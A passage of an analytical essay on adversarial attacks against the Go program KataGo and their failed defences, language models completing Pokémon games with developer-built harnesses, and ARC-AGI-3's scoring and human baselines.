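Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. It still captured rings, although it built them slightly differently. The repair looked fairly promising at this point, because the attacker was winning about half its games instead of nearly all of them, and each gain in its win rate took more computing power than before. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more of this repair training,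 exploiting KataGo would require too much computing power to be practical.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested that hope. Their first defence was Wu's repair, which he had continued to expand. He had added ring positions that other players found, and the share of self-play games starting from prepared positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent.

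Researchers trained new attackers against KataGo's network of December 2023. One found another ring attack. A second exploited a different weakness, where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. Against the network of May 2024, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0%. The researchers then trained a new attacker, which won 75% of its games with another kind of ring.

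| KataGo network | Time spent training on ring positions | New attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Wins against deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The win rates rose after May 2023, when they should have kept falling if the repairs were adding up. The trend is not clean, because the attackers differed in how long they trained and probably in luck. But the attacks did not clearly require more computing power either. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a longer version of the study, estimates that the four attackers' total training took 10%, 13%, 13% and 9% of the computing power used to train the networks they beat.

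The second defence was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. In its half of each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. The ninth attacker, which it had not met in training, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

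Two other attackers, trained separately, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, so the arms race provided some protection. It also seems to have made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the undefended KataGo of 2022 beat the defended version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

The third defence replaced the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is alive, and that the rule fails for large groups. That would explain the errors with rings, because no small stretch of a ring shows that it closes. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, a design in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. They estimate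 that, with 32,768 visits, it plays at the level of top humans.

The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. An attacker trained further against the new program won 78% at 65,536 visits. Because the new program is a transformer, convolutional networks can't be the sole cause of the weakness, though a larger transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, as Kong and colleagues did with Chomp. A program that plays only against itself can learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings.

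A repair to one network may not carry over to the next. KataGo was once weak at a complicated opening called the "flying dagger", and training on hand-made positions fixed this. The new transformer program was trained without those positions. The weakness apparently returned when the professional Ryan Li played the opening against it, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website.

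No defence published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have held against newly trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues mention one partial success from 2024, ResTNet, a hybrid of the two network designs. It handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. KataGo has moved to larger networks since the tests of May 2024, so it's unclear how vulnerable the current version is.

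### Average strength and the worst case

These results separate a program's average-case performance, which is how well it does against the opponents it normally meets, from its worst-case performance, which is how well it does against its hardest opponent. People usually treat the two as one measure.

KataGo's average-case performance is clearly strong. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour. Beforehand he had called winning an even game "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. In the deciding game he used an ordinary Go strategy, avoiding complicated fights and concentrating on securing territory.

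The best human player isn't confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone head start, while Pelrine could give it nine stones and win. They played different versions of the program under different conditions, so the handicaps aren't strictly comparable. Even so, no one could have predicted both results from a single figure for KataGo's strength.

One reading is that KataGo never learned the concept of a living group, only patterns that agree with it on the positions that come up in self-play. Each repair would then extend the agreement to one more kind of position. The main support for this reading is a comparison with human players, who see the various ring attacks as the same attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* concludes that a person who can defeat one can almost certainly defeat them all. KataGo, however, trained on many kinds of ring and still lost to a new kind.

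The rival reading is that any player, human or machine, would lose to an opponent that could search for its blind spots for long enough. No player can play Go perfectly, so blind spots must exist. People have practised against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this blind spot before them. They found it by training a program for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor, against an opponent that could not change its play. No human champion has faced that. A person who lost to a ring would watch for it in the next game, so it would be fairer to compare people with KataGo and its training together, which did learn to resist each attack once Wu had added the positions. If we want to know how well something plays Go, its average strength describes nearly every game it will ever play.

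This second reading is right that the mere existence of a winning attack proves little, but it explains less well why the blind spots are so easy for people to see. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard they call human robustness. An observer who knows everything about the game may hand some of the program's decisions to an ordinary human player. The program fails the standard if there are moments when that player, without hindsight, would reliably and deliberately get a much better result. KataGo fails even when the player is an amateur, because an amateur could stop the ring attacks virtually every time by capturing the stones in the middle.

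The standard is one-sided, since KataGo would choose a better move than the amateur in most other positions, and nobody proposes to fail people for that. But it does show that KataGo's losses are not just due to Go being hard.

### What evidence would separate the readings

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two testable possibilities. KataGo may almost have the right concepts, with a bug or two that further training could remove, or there may always be another exploit no matter how many problems its developer fixes.

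Some early evidence suggested that the weakness was a bug in one part of the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity differed most clearly in a few components of the network's 26th layer, and training on ring positions changed those components in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The later attacks make it less likely that a repair there could remove the weakness for good.

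A better test would train KataGo on some kinds of ring and test it on kinds that were not in its training, varying the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside. A program that had the concept should judge the new kinds about as well as the old. The nine-round arms race comes close to this test, and its results favour the first reading. However, each attacker was trained specifically to find failures, so it may find a rare mistake even in a program that is nearly always right. A fixed set of rings, chosen in advance, would show how common the mistakes are.

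Another possible test is how much compute an attack takes. If KataGo has only a limited number of faults, each repair should make the next attack take more compute, until it takes about as much as KataGo's own training. The figures up to May 2024 show no such rise. Tseng and colleagues would like to see ways of generating many different attacks with less compute, and training methods that generalise from a few. A program that became safe after a handful of examples would have learned something like the human concept, while one that needed thousands of variants might only have had its gaps filled one at a time.

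The second reading also implies that a similar search against a strong human player would find mistakes that look just as silly to a beginner. Nobody has tested this, and no one can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a person. Training an attacker against a network that imitates human play would be a partial substitute, but the attacker might find only the network's own faults, so its best tricks would also have to work on real players.

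## Language models playing Pokémon

KataGo learned Go only by playing it. The language models that played Pokémon in 2025 were trained on a very wide range of text, and there is no sign that their developers trained them to play this game.

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, released in 1996, are almost the same game. The player explores a region seen from above, catches creatures, and uses them to fight other trainers' creatures. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders. A player with all eight badges can enter Victory Road, a cave with boulder puzzles, and then face a final series of opponents.

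When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it presented progress in Pokémon Red as a measure of the model's ability. Dianne Na Penn, who led research for the company's product team, told The Information that multiple-choice questions can't measure how well a model handles a task with a goal. Pokémon takes thousands of decisions, and the player has to navigate, remember what happened hours earlier and plan ahead. The game is also mostly forgiving. A player who loses a fight returns to an earlier healing centre and can try again, so even a slow and confused player may finish.

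Finishing a Pokémon game is not hard for a program built to do it. Readers of *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025), a LessWrong post by Julian Bradshaw, discussed a hand-written program that had finished Pokémon Red in 1 hour 48 minutes. The interesting question was whether a general model could finish the game without training on it.

### A game the models had read about

The models had not practised Pokémon Red and Blue, but the games were not new to them, because their training data included detailed walkthroughs that fans had posted online. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* (2025) reported that Claude could name each gym leader and give the order in which to beat them.

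This knowledge sometimes decided how far a model got. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), another LessWrong post, Google's Gemini got much further than an early Claude because it had memorised that the player leaves Cerulean City by cutting down a tree on the east side. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), a blogger reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, wrote in its reasoning which city to visit for an errand, 141 turns before the game gave it the parcel that starts the errand.

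Half-remembered facts could also mislead the models. In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), Bradshaw and his readers followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts to reach Cerulean City. Claude knew that Route 4 leads there, but it kept looking for a way along the route that avoided Mt. Moon, the cave in the middle. When it strayed into the cave, it lost fights on purpose so that the game would put it back outside. Later models looked for healing centres with red roofs, which appear in the sequels but not in Cerulean City in *Pokémon Red*. One of Bradshaw's readers reported that Claude had instructions to trust its notes over what it remembered about the game.

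The models seem to have known the plot and roughly where important items were, but very little about how to solve individual puzzles, so recall doesn't explain how they got through the mazes. Because of their knowledge of the plot and items, the right human comparison is someone who has read every guide to the game but never played it, rather than a child new to the game.

### From Mt. Moon to Victory Road

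David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, livestreamed Claude's attempts at Pokémon. In its second run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, a cave with only a few levels. It won two badges but got no further, because it never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. That run ended at 35,000 actions. Before the third run, Claude got a new memory system with short-term and long-term note files. It then lost a fight, reappeared before Mt. Moon, and deleted its notes on the cave because it wrongly concluded that it had already got through.

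Bradshaw thought a six-year-old would have done better. One of his readers, Sam Marks, was less sure. When Marks was eight or nine, he couldn't leave the first room of the same game, because the player has to stand on a rug and press down to exit. He added that so many people had this trouble that the makers of FireRed, the 2004 remake, made the rug stick out. Bradshaw replied that people are much better at getting unstuck. Marks later accepted a nine-year-old as a fairer comparison, and suspected that Claude's main problem was its memory.

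Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at Pokémon Blue on 28 March 2025. The model finished on 2 May after 813 hours, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Zhang had changed the harness during the run as difficulties came up. He started a second run on 22 May with a fixed harness, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours. The second run also used a newer version of the model, so the halved time can't be attributed to the harness alone.

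In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, while the company's earlier model o3 took 18,184, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Step counts are a poor way to compare different projects, because the number of button presses that fit into a step depends on the harness.

Zhang's next experiment allowed a better comparison. His *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes how he had the two models race through the same game, a longer sequel, on his stream. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* reported that Gemini 3 Pro finished in 17 days, when Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote a tool for entering a whole series of buttons, which the harness had not allowed.

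Claude took longer. Opus 4.5, which began in late 2025, spent over 50,000 steps in Silph Co., an office building. It needed a key card that was lying on the floor, but it treated items on the floor as worthless and often failed to notice them. It spent another 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers. *Claude Plays Pokémon: Opus 4.5 follow-up* (2026) reports that at 230,000 steps it had all eight badges but was stuck in Victory Road. The post's main lesson is that persistence is very effective, since a person playing that badly would have given up.

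Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps and then spent months stuck there, in an area where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open the way. One viewer disputed the obvious explanation that Claude couldn't see the switches, having watched it notice the odd-looking tile and dismiss it as decoration. At one point it had also recorded what a switch looked like, but it deleted the note while tidying its files. If the viewer is right, the failure was at least as much one of reasoning and memory as of vision, and sharper images alone would not have fixed it.

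Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes this to accumulated small improvements rather than a breakthrough. Opus 4.7 also had some luck, because it had thrown away an item that teaches a creature to dig its way out of caves. Earlier Claudes had used that skill when they were confused, which reset the puzzles they were working on.

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* claimed that Fable 5 had beaten FireRed using only images of the screen and a minimal harness. A blogger tried to replicate this with an equally sparse harness, and Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns. The attempt stopped at 2,000 turns, so it supports Anthropic's claim only for the start of the game.

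### What the harnesses supplied

In April 2025, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI struggled to leave the first room without a carefully developed harness, according to Bradshaw's comparison. The Claude and Gemini harnesses were broadly similar. Both supplied advice on how to play, labelled screenshots, facts read directly from the game's memory, a place for notes, help finding routes, and a second copy of the model that criticised the first.

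Gemini received fuller labels and a text map that filled in as it explored. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) discusses a finding from Google's report that these gave Gemini enough information to play roughly as well without seeing the screen. Zhang defends the map in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his account of the project, arguing that people build such maps in their heads and models at the time couldn't.

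Many of the parts were patches for particular failures:

| Part of the harness | Weakness it addressed | Use in another game |
|---|---|---|
| Grid and labels on the screen, facts from the game's memory | Misreading the picture | The grid suits any game on square tiles, but someone has to find the facts again for each game |
| Text map (Gemini) | Losing track of explored places | Most games of exploration |
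| Pathfinder (Gemini, April 2025) | Getting lost in mazes | Any game with a known layout |
| Boulder Puzzle Strategist (Gemini) | Unreliable play in Victory Road | Other block-pushing puzzles |
| Critic (both) | Going round in loops | Almost any long task |
| Summaries and note files (both) | Limited memory | Almost any long task |
| Zoom and saved screenshots (Claude, 2026) | Missing or forgetting visual details | Any game played from images |
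| Hint about the Lift Key (Gemini) | Not talking to one character twice | None |

The Pathfinder shows how a general tool can come from a specific failure. Gemini had got lost in a maze in the Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's base, so on 14 April Zhang added the Pathfinder, another copy of Gemini whose only job was to plan routes. It usually did this by working through a breadth-first search in its written reasoning, marking every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reached the goal. Gemini then solved the maze.

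The method would work in any maze, and the model itself carried it out, but Zhang, not the model, noticed that route planning was the problem and that a separate copy of the model would help. One reader of Bradshaw's comparison pointed out that Gemini also had a better navigation tool. It could plan a route halfway across an explored map, while Claude's could only reach places on the screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around a distant wall.

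The Boulder Puzzle Strategist, another copy of Gemini, had the narrower purpose of working out sequences of pushes for the puzzles in Victory Road. Gemini could sometimes solve these without it, so it mainly improved reliability. It might help in another game about pushing blocks but would be useless in most others.

The critic in Zhang's harness gave both general and game-specific help. Every 25 turns, it reviewed Gemini's last 100 actions and suggested what to do next. Such a review can reveal that the player is stuck in a loop, which is useful in almost any game. But the suggestions took the form of a walkthrough that the critic produced from its training data, often with mistakes, and it could not have drawn on such data for an unseen game. The harness also summarized the accumulated text about every 100 actions, which is useful more widely. The *Gemini 2.5* report found that Gemini played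 worse once that text grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Zhang says he never gave specific hints, apart from telling Gemini to talk to a gang member twice to get the Lift Key. But Bradshaw reports that Zhang also told Gemini to stay on one floor of the Rocket Hideout and solve its maze. Gemini left the floor anyway, but a more general tool introduced afterward worked.

Hershey both added to Claude's harness and removed parts of it. For Opus 4.7, he added the zoom and a store of saved screenshots, and let Claude enter longer sequences of buttons. By then he had also removed the critic, some hints about the graphics, and much of the general advice. Opus 4.7 could see the Victory Road switches without zooming in, so the zoom probably doesn't explain its success. One viewer thought the ability to press the same button several times in a row mattered more, because it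 let Claude escape random encounters in the cave without filling its memory. Nobody knows how Opus 4.6 would have done with the new harness, because runs are too long and expensive to repeat for every combination of model and harness.

### One harness for several models

Separating the model's contribution from the harness's requires keeping one fixed while changing the other. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a comparison. It says that the separate projects give no way to tell, for example, whether Gemini 3 Pro's 173-hour completion was better than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road.

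The researchers chose a much shorter task, playing Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, and divided it into 15 milestones. Every player uses the same game server, and the researchers describe each system by the information it receives about the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets and any extra training. They ran five leading models in their own harness, which includes a route-finding program, copies of the model that specialize in fights and puzzles, and another copy that checks whether the player has met an objective. In their 2025 competition, six of 22 teams completed the route.

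| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Fastest human player tested | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best team using only a language model and harness | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the researchers' harness, on average | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the researchers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

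With the harness fixed, the choice of model mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least two and a half times as long as Gemini 3 Flash did on average. But the harness mattered more. Without one, leading models made almost no progress, wandering or repeating actions that had failed. The same kinds of models also lost track of where they were in the game when run in ordinary programming harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI.

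These times understate the quality of some models' decisions, because the game keeps running while a model thinks. The team that completed the route in the fewest steps, 649, ranked fifth by time. Heatz had the fastest time despite needing 1,608 steps, because it made each one much faster. The team had a general language model break the route into subgoals and write a script for each. It then trained a specialist neural network to imitate the scripts and improved it with reinforcement learning.

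Karten and colleagues also ran Pokémon battle contests, where specialist programs trained on millions of battles did far better than language models. The researchers compared 16 models' battle skill with their results on 49 other tests. Two underlying factors explained 91% of the variation in the other tests but only 27% of the variation in battle skill. Karten and colleagues conclude that Pokémon measures something nearly independent of those tests. That conclusion seems too strong for such a small sample, especially since battle skill had a correlation of 0.77 with the closest test. Still, the result suggests that a model's scores in mathematics and programming don't predict its battle skill very well.

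### Breadth, or the developers' intelligence

Someone who takes these runs as evidence of general intelligence can point out that the language models finished without any known training to play the game, and that the same models could also write software and answer questions about history. In *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues trained agents on Red itself, and the agents completed only the beginning. A small network did finish the game in February 2025, but its makers had shaped its rewards around the plot, for example by giving it extra reward for exploring a gym until it had beaten the leader. Some viewers wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon after all the publicity. Another replied that the company would surely have done so earlier, and that the improvement was no different in kind from previous ones.

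The models also received less help as they improved. By early 2026, Gemini had finished Blue without the text map, the ready-made pathfinding and boulder agents, or precomputed information about which squares it could walk on, though it could still write its own route-finding programs. Claude finished without its critic. If the models' success had depended mainly on the developers' ideas, removing so many of them should have prevented these wins.

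People get help too, though it is less visible. Another of Bradshaw's readers, who had tested games for developers, noted how much effort goes into finding and changing the places where human players get stuck. The rug in FireRed is one such change. A harness could be seen as the same kind of help for a model with poor vision and memory.

Those who credit the developers can fairly reply that the hard part of getting unstuck is often recognising why one is stuck, and that in the early runs a person did this. A friend of Bradshaw's who watched Claude 3.7 Sonnet closely guessed that a little human guidance once an hour would have got it ten times further. If that is even roughly right, the amount of help is a poor measure of its effect, because a few well-chosen interventions could account for most of a run's progress. In the March 2025 discussion, Cole Wyeth predicted that a lab would eventually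 beat the game and that people would read too much into it, since the training data contained advice on how to do it and the harness would keep the model on course.

That describes Gemini's first run rather well. The second run had no intervention, but Zhang had built its harness while watching the same model family fail at the same obstacles. In Chollet's terms, much of the new skill comes from the priors. This is like retaking an exam with notes written by someone who had seen the questions. It remains largely true even when models write some of the harness code themselves, as Claude did for Hershey, if people decide what the code should do.

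This criticism applies less to the 2026 runs, in which the models still finished after developers had removed much of this help. The remaining harnesses were not neutral, though, since Hershey also made changes that suited Claude's known weaknesses. The stronger objection to the later runs is that the models already knew about the game, and no change to a harness can remove that knowledge. These runs are good evidence that a model can turn what it has read into a very long series of mostly sensible actions, but weak evidence that it could do the same in a game nobody has described. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at FireRed but scored low on ARC-AGI-3, which is consistent with this interpretation.

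*Anthropic updates Claude's founding document* (2026) summarises a report that Hershey applies lessons from the Pokémon project to the systems he helps customers build. However, Hershey, rather than the model, is transferring those lessons to new tasks. A harness that made a model more general would have to work on another game without its developer adapting it first. A later experiment tested one harness this way on two ARC-AGI-3 games.

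## A harness that solved one ARC-AGI-3 game and failed another

The experiment took place while ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, was preparing ARC-AGI-3 for release in March 2026. The first two ARC-AGI tests used static puzzles. The player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Language models eventually became good at these puzzles, and ARC Prize believes this was partly because they had been trained on large numbers of similar ones, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning. ARC-AGI files number the colours this way, but the prompt did not include the numbering.

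ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player may have up to five keys, an undo key and the option to click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. The prompt states that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but doesn't include the rules or what counts as winning.

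Chollet's measure of intelligence discounts what a player already knows, so the designers tried to limit the knowledge the games require. A player needs to understand that objects persist and collide, that shapes have symmetries and an inside and outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They gave each game a code, such as TR87, because a name might reveal the goal.

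Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether a single program could solve two of them and be no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This is a practical version of Chollet's idea of comparing games by the length of the programs that play them.

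| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone can play them |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models through their providers' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | The ARC Prize competition |

The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games should help less with them. Lukas Donkers, one of the developers, told the newsletter Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that they are kept secret because, if the games leaked, AI companies could train their models on them.

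### A first attempt at CD82

In the public game CD82, which ARC Prize discusses in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the player has a container of paint and a pattern in the top left corner of the screen. A new player doesn't know what either is for, so it makes sense to start by pressing keys and watching what happens. One key turns the container and another pours the paint.

The player then has to connect these discoveries. The direction the container faces affects where the paint goes, and the pattern in the corner is a target to copy. A player who understands both can stop experimenting and plan: turn the container to the right position, pour, and repeat until the picture matches.

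Of the 11 people who tried CD82, eight finished all six levels and two never got past level 2. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize takes this to mean that getting started is the hard part, since most people who passed level 2 went on to finish.

### How the score works

The score measures how efficiently a player learns each game. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed and squares the result. If a person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model gets (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. With 20 actions it would get 25%. Under the original rules, no level could score more than 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the score doesn't depend on how long a model thinks or runs calculations.

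The squaring is meant to discourage brute force. In a 2025 preview competition, the two leading programs had searched as many of the available actions as they could, hoping to find a winning combination. In practice, the model in the example would not get its 1%, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model on any level once it has used five times as many actions as a person, which here means after 50.

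Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, which gives results like these:

| Levels completed | Actions compared with the human baseline | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | Three times as many | 0.5% |
| Level 1 only | The same | 4.8% |
| Levels 1 to 3 | Twice as many | 7.1% |
| All six | Twice as many | 25% |
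| Levels 1 to 5 | The same | 71.4% |

The overall score is the average across all the games. The formula strongly favours efficiency. In the last two rows, a player who solves the whole game slowly gets about a third of the score of one who plays efficiently but never solves the last level.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each candidate, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. It used the second-lowest number of actions on each level as the human baseline.

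At launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans scored 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The two scores measure different things. The human score means that at least two people finished each game, and doesn't measure how an average person did. On the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. All ten players solved R11L, but only two of 14 solved BP35.

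The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also warned that the test doesn't measure people and machines on the same scale. *momom2's shortform* is harsher, calling the comparison "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The baseline comes only from people who succeeded, the formula penalizes anyone slower, and the cap hides any advantage a machine might have.

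ARC Prize revised the scoring in April 2026 because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to match. The cap on level scores also meant that someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%. The baseline is now the median number of actions among people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts when the number of people is even. A level can now score up to 115%, which can make up for a lower score on another level.

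ARC Prize says the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. That is more than the top score at launch, which was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The revision addresses the complaint about exceptional players, but the baseline still excludes everyone who failed the level.

The formula exaggerates the gap between people and models, but the gap would exist without it. A model that completed every level just before the cutoff would score roughly 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at launch, so it must have left most levels unfinished.

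### The Duke experiment

Each ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, so a plain record of recent screens soon exceeds what a language model can take in at once. Alexis Fox, Junlin Wang, Paul Rosu and Bhuwan Dhingra of Duke University built a harness that keeps the record outside the model, which can search it and write Python programs to analyse it. A program could, for example, compare two screens and list the cells that changed.

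The team developed the harness on three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and it solved all three in about as many actions as people needed. ARC Prize then tested it on the full public set, which the team had not been able to see. It reports extremely uneven results and illustrates them with two games:

| Game | Opus 4.6 without the harness | Opus 4.6 with the harness | People who finished the game |
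|---|---|---|---|
| TR87 (the model played a variant) | 0.0% | 97.1% | 6 of 12 |
| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2 of 14 |

The team developed the harness on three games, which included neither TR87 nor BP35. If both were new to the team, as ARC Prize's account implies, then the 97.1% on TR87 shows successful transfer, and the experiment shows that the harness helped with one unseen game but not another. ARC Prize instead concludes that a harness's success on games its makers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't, and The Decoder likewise describes TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar.

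The overall result supports this reading, assuming the team didn't adapt the harness to the other public games before submitting its score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 50.2% for the Duke harness on the public set. Perfect scores on the three development games would contribute only 12 points to that average, so the harness must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22.

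#### What the pair of results rules out

Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on TR87, so it must have been able to get the necessary information from the screen and use the controls. ARC Prize therefore says that neither perception nor the interface format is what holds leading models back.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the experiment shows. With the harness, Opus could use a program to examine the grid. It had no such tool in the official test and might still have misread the screen. A model that can read TR87 may also have trouble reading the screen in another game.

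*DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text-based games about discovering rules, offers some evidence that perception does matter. The paper rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text in place of grids, and did not find the efficiency advantage that people have on the originals. It calls the comparison crude, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature and the logic could not be copied exactly. Still, the result suggests that some of the human lead comes from skill at seeing and handling space, not only from skill at learning rules.

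#### Why BP35 might have failed

BP35's difficulty may be part of the explanation, since it had the lowest completion rate of all the public games. It can't be the whole explanation, because at least ten of the 14 people completed six or more of its nine levels. Opus's score rounds to 0.0%, which means it completed no levels, or at best completed the first one using more than six times the baseline number of actions.

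The harness may work best in games whose rules a program can easily detect by comparing screens. The three development games may also have had more in common with TR87 than with BP35. Two games are too few to decide between these explanations. A better test would use many unseen games that people find similarly difficult and check which features of the games predict whether the harness helps.

### Right about the keys, wrong about the game

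ARC Prize's May 2026 analysis examines how models fail without such a harness. It covers 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but did not understand the action's role in the game. In CD82, Opus knew by step 4 that one key turned the container and by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container and then pour to copy the target. In CN04, it discovered by step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it, which was the right approach. But it tried to make whole shapes overlap, and later mistook changes in the top row of the screen for progress.

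Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated LS20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, and CD82 as a sand simulation or the colour-filling game Flood-It. The designers had removed the cultural knowledge that might help, but models still applied knowledge that didn't fit. Claude had a similar problem in Pokémon when it searched for a way around Mt. Moon.

Sometimes a model won a level with the wrong theory. In KA59, Opus completed level 1 in 37 actions under the theory that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus concluded that it had to click on each target to fill it, and it got no further. Its score for the game was 2.04%, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions for level 1. Opus therefore played that level fairly efficiently, but the first of seven levels is worth only 1/28 of the total.

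The two models tended to go wrong in opposite ways. Opus settled on a theory quickly and kept acting on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including correct ones, but had trouble committing to any. In AR25, GPT-5.5 noticed that movements were mirrored, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus understood the mirroring by step 4 and finished level 1. On level 2 it found it could move the mirror's axis, but then invented rules about punching holes.

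People's results on the same games help to show which of these failures are unusual:

| Game | Opus 4.7 | People |
|---|---|---|
| CD82 | Scored 0% | At least 10 of 11 completed two levels or more |
| CN04 | Scored 0% | At least 8 of 12 completed three levels or more |
| AR25 | Completed level 1 | 9 of 10 completed five levels or more |
| KA59 | Completed level 1 | 5 of 10 completed five levels or more; the other 5 completed one or none |

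ARC Prize rightly says that beating a level isn't the same as understanding it, and uses KA59 as an example. But half the people who played KA59 got no further than Opus, so Opus's failure there is weak evidence that it lacks something people have. The other three games are much better evidence, because nearly everyone got further than Opus.

The analysis is less certain for GPT-5.5, whose reasoning was not visible in the standard test. ARC Prize ran it again in a setup that encouraged it to describe its reasoning, which may have changed how it played.

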